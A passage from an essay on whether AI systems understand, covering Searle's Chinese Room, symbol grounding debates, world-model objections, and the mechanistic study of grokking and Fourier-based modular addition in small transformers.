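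Ability theorists can often settle such cases with more behavioural tests, such as giving the man a new Russian sentence or rewording a question that a model got wrong. Cases where the model fails under every condition they try are harder, because the model may lack the ability or they may not have found the conditions that bring it out. Mechanistic evidence can help distinguish these possibilities. If researchers found a working circuit for judging syllogisms and a separate mechanism that overrode it, they would have reason to expect better answers when the second mechanism was inactive.

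### Where the two accounts part

On a model-based account, two systems with all the same abilities could differ in what they understand if their internal workings differed in the right way. On the simplest version of that account, a system could also understand something without being able to do anything with it. Ability theorists deny that either is possible.

| Case | Ability-based verdict | Model-based verdict |
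|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP, with gaps in its table | Does not understand falling objects, because it fails at new times | Does not understand them, because it contains no general relationship between time and distance |
| EQUATION | Understands, within the range where its answers are good | Understands, because it contains and uses the formula |
| Complete table of clock sums | Understands the sums, unless understanding also requires explaining them or extending them to other clocks | Does not understand them |
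| Block's conversation machine | Understands, if sensible conversation is the ability that matters | Does not understand |
| Person whose brain encodes a law that they always misapply | Does not understand the law | Understands it, unless the account also requires successful use |
| Physicist who becomes paralysed | Understands, if the ability remains but the physicist cannot display it | Understands |

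Block's machine is physically impossible, but a complete table of clock sums is easy to build. A small network trained on all 144 sums might have memorized them, and a perfect score would not show whether it had, because there would be no unseen sums left to test it on.

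## The view that neither mechanism nor behaviour is enough

Suppose researchers examined a network trained on the 144 clock sums and found that it used a general procedure rather than a table of memorized answers. Defenders of both earlier accounts would have good reason to say that it understood the sums. Others would still ask whether it understood that its symbols stood for hours, or for anything at all. They think a system could follow a general procedure and perform perfectly without understanding anything.

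### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about short stories, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. If a man in a story was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though the story didn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

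Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tests this claim by imagining that he does the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English, which tell him what shapes to pass out in response to the shapes that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions and the shapes he returns answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. His argument has three premises:

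1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.

It follows that running the program is not enough for understanding. Searle lets his opponents choose any program, so he concludes that no program is enough by itself. In his view, this is because a program handles symbols only by their shapes. The symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning there are rules for manipulating them but they don't stand for anything.

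Block's English speaker who memorizes Chinese replies is in a similar position, but Block blames the crudeness of the processing, so a better process might fix the problem. Searle's operator already follows a program, which can be as sophisticated as we like. If he were given rules for column addition using symbols he had never seen, he could add numbers of any length without realizing that the symbols were numerals. Replacing a table with an algorithm therefore does not answer Searle's objection.

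Searle's objection also applies to a program that copies the brain's algorithm. In one reply to him, a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. He thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. By this reasoning, researchers who found that a network's circuits matched those of a human brain step by step would still not have shown that the network understood.

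Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as machines of a kind. He holds that the brain's physical and chemical properties produce understanding, and that other materials might produce it too. He says it is an empirical question which materials could, but he does not identify the properties a material would need.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, a computer could likewise understand a story even if its processor did not. Chen and colleagues allow for this kind of answer. The system S in "Does S understand T?" can be a distributed one, such as a scientific community, and its understanding need not belong to any single member.

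Searle responds by imagining that he memorizes the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. A defender might say that he contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbol follows which. He adds that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

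If Searle memorizes the rules and still knows no Chinese, that does not prove that nothing inside him understands it. Part of a person's brain, for example, works out how far away things are from the slight differences between what the two eyes see, though most people could not do that calculation or describe it. But Searle's opponents have not proved that something inside him does understand Chinese. They need a reason beyond the good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

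A defender of the systems reply could try to exclude the stomach by requiring that a system have states that stand for restaurants and hamburgers. They would then have to explain what makes a state stand for a hamburger.

### The octopus and the dictionary

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn what the text means. They defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. The training text contains only the expressions, which they called form, and they argued that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it.

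They illustrated this with a story about an octopus, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it knows no English and has no experience of the things the messages describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus is intelligent, unlike Block's machine, but it has had no contact with coconuts, so it is hard to see how its signals for "coconut" could be about them.

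Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they consider a version in which the castaways might never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. The models' answers count against Bender and Koller's prediction about performance, but Bender and Koller could still be right about meaning.

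The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem in 1990, when he asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad suggests that a learner could solve this problem by connecting a small set of words, perhaps as few as a thousand, directly to the world. They would have to use their senses and movements to find out, by trial and error, which features distinguish one kind of thing from another. They could then learn the remaining words from descriptions.

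### How text might connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because teachers and books connect them to people who have. Similarly, a language model is trained on text from people who deal with the world, so it is connected to the world through them.

The comparison is imperfect because, on Harnad's view, someone who reads about uranium has already learned some words directly, perhaps including "metal" and "heavy", whereas a model trained on text has learned none that way. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world is a substantial difference. Their example shows that a person can acquire one word second-hand, but not that a system could acquire all its words that way.

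Adding a camera would not obviously help. Searle considers a robot whose camera sends symbols into the room and whose legs move in response to the symbols he sends out, and says he would still be manipulating symbols by their shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about cameras by imagining brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to continue the recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to the sight and sound of dogs, but it would have learned this from records of other people's contact with dogs, much as a language model does.

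Another reply to Bender and Koller is that contact matters less than they think. According to conceptual-role theories, a word gets at least part of its meaning from its connections with other words, as "bachelor" does from "unmarried" and "male". Text is full of such connections, and some of them reflect relations in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, an early large language model, saw some colour names paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours. It then did well at producing codes for colour names whose codes it had not seen. In another study, researchers found mappings between the internal representations of 12 language models trained only on text and those of 14 vision models trained only on images. Anders Søgaard, who worked on that study, has proposed that an AI system could ground its words by learning such a mapping. Eichholtz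 (2023) discusses this proposal in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*.

A matching structure is not enough, because the same structure can match more than one thing. A mirror image of a street plan preserves the distance between every pair of corners, so nobody could tell from the distances alone which version showed the real town. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this objection for ordinary words, but allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", which may have no meaning beyond their role in reasoning.

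### Functions acquired in training

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a process of selection must have given it the function of doing so. The second condition is needed because many things carry information without being able to misrepresent anything. Smoke carries information about fire, but a puff of smoke without a fire is not a mistake. Some neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so if one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function, and we can say that it misrepresents the scene.

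Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can acquire such functions through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common method, people rank the model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and training then favours answers like those ranked highly. Training preserves the internal states that help the model give true answers because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough to produce such functions. For example, a model that predicts moves in a board game does better if one of its states tracks the board.

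People can reward only what they believe to be true, so a state that tracked people's beliefs about uranium would earn the same rewards as one that tracked uranium itself, even where those beliefs are wrong. This makes it unclear which of the two states training selects. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state can have a function and still fail often, as when a prey animal repeatedly mistakes harmless noises for a predator. This is a good reply to the objection that models make frequent mistakes, but it does not settle what the state is about.

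They also do not offer an account of understanding, and they say that a system could have states with content without understanding language or being conscious. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding achieves in that case. It would at least remove the objection that a model does not understand uranium because nothing inside it is about uranium.

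### Requirements of history and experience

Chen and colleagues treat the right causal history as a requirement that someone could add to either a model-based or an ability-based account. Suppose a fault filled a computer's memory with random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights exactly. As with Block's machine, it doesn't matter that this would never happen. The two networks would give the same answers by the same mechanism. But under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, only the trained network's states would be about anything, because no process selected the other's. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the conditions.

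Other philosophers think that understanding requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues report that earlier writers tended to dismiss this idea, while some recent ones consider something like conscious imagining essential. For example, someone may already know that the Sun has about 1.3 million times the Earth's volume. If they then look at a bowling ball beside a peppercorn, standing for the Sun and the Earth, they seem to gain a deeper understanding of that fact, or perhaps a kind of understanding that no being without consciousness could have.

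The peppercorn example doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison also gives people new abilities, such as estimating how many Earths would fit side by side across the Sun. A system without experience might be able to do that too, and a defender of the requirement would have to explain what the system still failed to understand.

Testing for experience is harder than testing for an ability. Searle says we attribute mental states to dogs and apes for roughly two reasons: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and they are made of similar stuff to us. The second reason does not apply to a language model. The model's behaviour is also poor evidence of experience, because the model learned from text in which people describe their experiences and could produce similar descriptions without having experiences.

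If researchers found the features that lead a model to say it is picturing the Sun, they would know why it said so, but not whether it was true. Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge by changing a single feature, which shows how easily a model's statements about itself can be false. To infer experience from a mechanism, researchers would need to know which mechanisms produce experience, and there is no agreed theory of that.

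### Dominoes, proofs and electrons

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having a world model is not the same as understanding the world as humans do, though they don't deny that AI systems could understand it. They define a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, like the representations of board positions that researchers found in Othello-GPT. They give three cases from earlier philosophical work.

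The first is an imaginary computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter described in 2007. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so the chains can carry one signal after another. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. A row called the "divisor stretch" falls if the network finds a divisor, but with 641 it stays standing. Someone who tracked every domino could explain this only by saying that no falling domino reached that row, whereas a better explanation is that 641 is prime.

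This is a good objection to a world model that represents only the positions of dominoes. Such a model could predict every fall, including those with 640 dominoes, without representing what 641 and 643 have in common. But a richer model could also represent whether the number is prime. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply. They object that if any abstraction can count as a state, no failure of understanding could refute the world-model approach. They are right about the approach in general, but a claim about a particular network can still be false. Researchers could look for a feature that is active for 641 and 643 but not for 640, then change it and see whether the network's prediction about the divisor stretch also changes.

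Gupta and Pruthi's second case is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime one greater than a multiple of four is the sum of two squares is a good example. It uses whole-number solutions of

x² + 4yz = p

where p is the prime. For p = 13 there are three solutions (x, y, z): (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs off the solutions and always leaves exactly one over, in this case (1, 1, 3), so the number of solutions must be odd. Swapping y and z also pairs solutions off, and because the total is odd, this swap must leave at least one unchanged. In that solution y equals z. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

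A reader can check all of this and have no idea why anyone would think of that equation or that rule. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model of the proof could likewise track the steps but could not pick out the key one, explain why a step was natural or outline the strategy. They take these tests from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities that we expect of someone who understands a proof.

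The case shows that checking a proof is not the same as understanding it. But everything Gupta and Pruthi find missing is an ability, so an examiner could test for it by asking questions. They give no reason to think that a system with all of Avigad's abilities would still fail to understand. They also don't show that a network could represent only the steps of a proof and not its strategy.

The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. When an electron jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one, the atom emits light whose energy equals the energy difference between the orbits. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that understanding a theory requires knowing what problem it was meant to solve. They say Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies, when classical physics predicted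 a continuous range. They argue that someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know what Bohr wanted to explain has not understood the theory as a solution to a problem.

This is the least persuasive of the three cases. A world model of Bohr's atom that included light would predict the separate frequencies, because they follow from the jumps. It would lack only the fact that earlier physics could not explain them. A student might not know that either and still correctly work out what light a hydrogen atom emits. Such a student seems to understand Bohr's atom but not why Bohr proposed it, and a system could understand either without the other.

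### Where mechanistic findings could help

Mechanistic evidence is most directly relevant to Gupta and Pruthi's objections, because those objections concern what a model represents. Researchers can look for a representation of primality or of a proof's strategy, then intervene on it to test whether the network uses it.

Mechanistic evidence bears on only some of the questions about meaning. In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) propose replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system's symbols are grounded with an audit of several conditions. One condition is that the relevant mechanisms are inside the system and, for stronger claims, that the system acquired them through learning or evolution. Researchers can check the first part by examining the network. To check the second, they also need a record of its training, because a network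 that got the same weights by chance would be identical inside. They could test whether fine-tuning strengthened the states that help the model give true answers by comparing copies saved before and after it.

Bender and Koller's argument is about what anyone could learn from text, so it applies before any model is trained. If researchers find an accurate map of colours in a model trained only on text, they have learned that text carries more information about the world than expected. Bender and Koller could still reply that the map is just more form, and answering them takes a theory of meaning as well as an experiment.

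Findings about a network's computations can't answer Searle, because he already lets his opponents assume any computation they like. The findings could be evidence for or against conscious experience only if we had a theory of which computations, if any, produce it.

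## Modular addition, where the mechanism settled the question

Modular addition is addition on a clock, and the modulus is the number of hours. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 55 plus 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. Several research groups have trained small networks on sums like this and examined them closely enough to tell whether the answers came from a memorized table or a procedure.

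### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of operations. One table was for division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. They trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11.

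The network got almost all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the unseen entries, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and its accuracy became nearly perfect only as training approached a million steps. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorized its examples. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher first noticed the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The effect is called grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien form of deep understanding, though a late jump in test accuracy doesn't by itself show understanding.

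Not every table led to grokking. For x³ + xy² + y with a modulus of 97, the networks only memorized the training set, even when it contained 95% of the entries, though a longer run might have led to generalization. For another table, when the training set contained between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing a further 1% increased the time to generalization by 40–50%.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found that the symbols formed a ring. They did not work out how the network used the ring.

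### How the network adds

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons performs addition modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs, with weight decay, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set) and rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000.

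The finished network treats numbers as angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, 55 lies at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees. Their sum is 401.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, the angle of 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

More generally, the network turns a number *a* into the angle *wa*, where

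w = 2πk / 113

and 2π is a full turn. The whole number *k* is the frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes around the circle. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the point on the circle. To add two angles given in this form, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

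sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 55 and 71 with k = 1, the first identity gives (−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees.

The network then has to turn this angle back into a number. It does so by giving every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each *c*, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store in its weights, so this step only requires multiplying by those weights and adding. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of full turns.

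A single slow wave would be a poor way to choose an answer. With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could reverse their order. A faster wave separates neighbours better but has near-misses elsewhere. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. The trained network can weight the five waves differently, but the principle is easiest to see if they count equally:

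| Frequency k | Score of 13 (right) | Score of 14 | Score of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14, the answer 21 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 13, because it is eight steps away and 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, 21 is almost on the opposite side of the circle from 13. Only 13 scores 1 at every frequency. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 29 and 110, total about 2.59 across the frequencies.

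Nanda and colleagues call this method Fourier multiplication, because breaking a pattern down into waves of different frequencies is known as Fourier analysis.

### Four lines of evidence

Many algorithms could produce the same answers, so the researchers had to show that the network used this one. They first looked for waves. In the numbers that represent the input symbols, only six of 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable strength, and five of those six also appeared in later parts of the network. The attention heads, the neurons and the logits all rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. Memorizing the sums would not require such regularity, but the waves alone do not show what the network does with them.

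The second line of evidence comes from the weights that connect the neurons to the logits. If the network uses the algorithm, these weights should contain ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) at each of the five frequencies. These patterns reproduced the weights with less than 0.55% error. The researchers then measured the neurons' combined activity in the ten corresponding directions. As the identities require, the activity matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained between 93% and 98% of its variation. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

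Next, the researchers examined individual parts of the network. The identities require multiplying one wave by another, and attention is a natural place to do this because an attention head multiplies the information at each position by the share of attention that position receives. In two of the four heads, the information and the attention shares both contained waves of the same frequency. The other two heads strengthened the waves for later use. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The 44 neurons that worked at frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

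The last line of evidence is the most persuasive because it comes from interventions. The researchers measured error by the network's loss, which is zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 100%, and about 4.7 when it gives all 113 answers the same probability. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Replacing the activity of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. The network's performance depended on the waves that the algorithm uses, and the rest of the activity in its logits made its answers slightly worse.

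Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from network to network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains how different starting weights can lead to different frequencies in an even simpler kind of network. Several frequencies grow within each neuron during training, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned outgrows the others. Each neuron then gives a noisy signal about the sum, but the noise cancels when the network adds the signals from hundreds of neurons.

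Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the same identities in a network that generates images. They used the letters A to W as the numbers of a 23-hour clock, and the network had to draw the letter for the sum. Their test was also stricter in one respect. If 5 + 7 was in the training set, so was 7 + 5, so the network could not answer a test question by swapping the order of a sum it had memorized. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the network could have answered only about 30% of the test pairs this way.

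Nanda and colleagues slightly overstated their result when they said they had "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm. They had identified what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how its neurons turned one into the other, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a closely related type of network that uses a variant called the Pizza algorithm. In that network, the MLP has to double an angle. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which gives the cosine the network needs. This explanation let them bound the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

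### What happened during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its logits except the key frequencies, which are the ones the algorithm uses. It measures how well the general algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network could do by memorization, assuming that memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and so survive the removal of a few.

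| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network stayed perfect on the training pairs and poor on the test pairs. But the rise in excluded loss shows that it was relying less and less on memorized answers, even for the training pairs. Its test performance improved suddenly only after the circuit had formed, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers, which needed larger weights than the circuit did.

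Grokking therefore looks sudden only when judged by the network's outputs. Three stages also appear in the account by He and colleagues, with memorization followed by two stages of generalization. They too attribute the change to competition between reducing the error and keeping the weights small. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some similar pressure, but explicit weight decay isn't always necessary, since Power and colleagues' million-step run used none.

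The two measures depend on hindsight, because the researchers identified the key frequencies from the finished network. They also say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### An algorithm that is present but masked

Late in circuit formation, the network contained a procedure for adding any two numbers and still did badly on pairs it had not seen. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found a more extreme case in networks with 256 neurons, trained on addition modulo 97 with 30% of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. The trained networks got 0.40% of unseen sums right, compared with about 1% for guessing.

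Swaroop then built an idealized copy of each network by replacing all the original weights with perfect waves. Each neuron had three waves, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. These waves kept the strongest frequency in the neuron's original weights and the three original phases (starting points). The copies got 95.8% of unseen sums right, on average over 15 networks. The result was similar for networks trained without wrong answers. When they had just fitted their training set, they got no unseen sums right, but their idealized copies got 85% right.

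Swaroop built part of the algorithm into the copies, but the trained networks supplied the relation between the phases. In neurons with clear waves, the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, as the algorithm requires. Copies made from random weights by the same method did no better than guessing. Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves, made them equally strong and discarded everything else. For networks that had just fitted their training set, copies with equally strong waves got 67–86% of unseen sums right and copies that kept the learned strengths got 37–63%, depending on how many training answers were wrong.

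The method can also miss an algorithm that works. Networks with a different type of neuron, tanh, got 99.6% of unseen sums right, but their idealized copies got 0.8% because the copying procedure did not allow for the slightly different relation between their phases. A failed extraction, like a failed probe, is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks what was being looked for.

Wrong answers in the training set do not always hide the procedure. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made 35% of the training answers wrong but trained on half of all pairs, compared with Swaroop's 30%. Without weight decay, their network memorized the wrong answers and also got nearly all unseen sums right. Different neurons handled memorization and addition. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons with the least regular waves, the network no longer reproduced the wrong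 answers but still added correctly. Removing the neurons with the most regular waves had the opposite effect. With enough weight decay, the network gave the correct answer even to training sums that had been labelled wrongly.

Swaroop's networks are harder to judge. They could not add, so on an ability-based account they did not understand addition. A model-based account implies the same if it requires a structure to contribute to success, at least for unseen sums. Someone might reply that the networks had the ability but something blocked it, as handcuffs stop a pianist from playing.

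That reply is more convincing when the researcher only removes something. Nanda and colleagues' restriction on the logits, for example, deletes the other waves and adds nothing, and with it the network generalized earlier in training than it did without it. Swaroop replaced every weight, which is more like building a new network from measurements of the old one. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha, 2026) describes an intermediate case. Probes on networks that had memorized wrong labels generalized better than the networks themselves, and Ketha then edited the networks' weights to transfer some of that generalization to their answers. The edit depended on what the probe had learned, so the improvement did not come entirely from the network.

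"Present but masked" thus covers a range of cases, and Swaroop's networks are better described as containing the materials for an algorithm than as knowing how to add.

### Small differences between training runs

Training the same network twice on the same data can produce one model that memorizes and one that generalizes. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) showed that a small difference can determine which. The network had only 11,856 parameters, and its main task was addition modulo 10. Ootani counted a run as grokking if accuracy on unseen sums reached 70% at any point.

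Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Training on four processor threads instead of one changes only that order. In 300 pairs of runs with identical data and starting weights, the switch changed the outcome 49 times. One network went from 80% accuracy to zero, and another from 25% to 100%. The overall rate hardly changed, with 74 networks grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip changed 19 outcomes out of 100, but the total numbers of networks that grokked were 86 and 85.

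The rate did change with other conditions, such as weight decay. Two runs in ten grokked without it, nine in ten with a moderate amount, and none with ten times as much. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked consistently with nominally the same amount as the highest of these, so the right amount depends on the rest of the set-up. Ootani's runs ended after at most 1,500 epochs, so some that counted as failures might have grokked later.

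Ootani did not find the circle that Nanda and colleagues had found in the representations of the input numbers. The networks that generalized had more regular waves in their outputs, but Ootani acknowledges that this is weak evidence of an algorithm, because the right answers to clock sums follow a regular pattern however a network produces them.

These networks are very small, and rounding may matter less in larger ones. Still, the results show that finding the Fourier algorithm in one network does not establish that another has it, even if both were trained with the same code and data. Researchers have to examine the particular network they want to make a claim about.

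### What was settled, and what made it possible

The evidence establishes that the networks Nanda and colleagues examined use a general procedure, not a table of memorized sums. A collection of shortcuts is also unlikely, because the logits worked better when the researchers removed everything outside the five frequencies. Some details remain approximate, since about one neuron in six did not fit its formula well and the five cosines left 5% of the variation in the logits unexplained. The ablations show that the network did not need the parts these formulas missed to answer correctly.

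The network still looks some things up. It stores a set of sines and cosines for each of its 113 input symbols, which it had to learn from examples, but it does not store a separate answer for each of the 12,769 pairs. A new symbol would have no angle until the network had been trained on sums that contained it.

In this case, a test on unseen pairs had already made a pure lookup table very unlikely. The mechanism matters more when there are no unseen pairs. He and colleagues trained most of their networks on all 529 sums of a 23-hour clock, so the evidence for a procedure had to come from inside the network. The weights of each of the 512 neurons followed waves of a single frequency, and the researchers proved that such neurons together pick out the right sum if their frequencies and phases are suitably varied.

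Four conditions made such a clear result possible. The researchers already understood the task and could recognize the trigonometric identities. There were few enough possible inputs that they could run the network on all of them and check each claim against all the answers. The network had only one layer and fewer than 250,000 weights. They also had full access to it, including the copies saved during training.

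Even with these advantages, Nanda and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work, and they note that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Without the first condition, the waves might have looked like an unexplained curiosity, as the ring did in Power and colleagues' plot.

### What the three views conclude

On a model-based account, this is about as strong as a case for understanding can be. Beckmann and Queloz use this network as their main example of principled understanding, the highest of their three tiers. They argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because the identities it relies on are true and unify many facts under one principle, and the network uses them consistently.

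Beckmann and Queloz add that the network's understanding is "crystallized", meaning that the circuit stays fixed once training ends. The network cannot work out a new principle when given a new kind of problem.

An ability theorist can agree that the network understands how to add on a 113-hour clock, since it gets nearly every sum right. Showing this hardly required dissecting the network, because the domain was small enough for the researchers to test every sum as well as check the mechanism completely. The ability is also narrow, since the network can't explain why 55 plus 71 is 13 and has no way to receive a question about a clock of a different size. It fails Hills's standard for understanding why something is so, even though the reason for the answer is, in a sense, built into its weights. A defender of the model-based account has to decide whether a reason that the network can use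 only to produce sums is enough for understanding.

Searle would not be persuaded, because the network handles its symbols without any information about what they stand for. His case is stronger given an observation by Power and colleagues that adding on a 96-hour clock and multiplying the numbers 1 to 96 modulo 97 produce the same table with different names for the entries. In a smaller example, renaming 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock as 1, 2, 4 and 3 turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 × 4 = 3, which is correct modulo 5. A network given only arbitrary symbols would have the same circuit in either case, so nothing in the circuit could determine whether the symbols stand for numbers being added or numbers being multiplied.

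## Whether compression shows understanding

Nanda and colleagues' network computes 12,769 sums from a much smaller set of stored sines and cosines. Some philosophers think understanding consists in this kind of compression. If they are right, researchers might be able to test whether a network understands by measuring how much it has compressed what it learned, even if nobody can work out its algorithm.

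### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked how a scientific explanation helps people understand the world. He rejected the idea that explanations work by making things familiar. People are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them, and physicists explain familiar things, such as the bending of light, with unfamiliar electromagnetic waves.

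Friedman's own answer starts from the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Physicists once had to accept several separate facts about gases, including how their pressure changes with temperature and how fast they diffuse. If a gas is a collection of molecules, these facts all follow from the laws of mechanics, which also explain the orbits of the planets and the fall of objects near the Earth. He argues that deriving only one of the facts would have replaced one unexplained fact with another, but deriving them all helps us understand more because it leaves fewer independent facts to accept.

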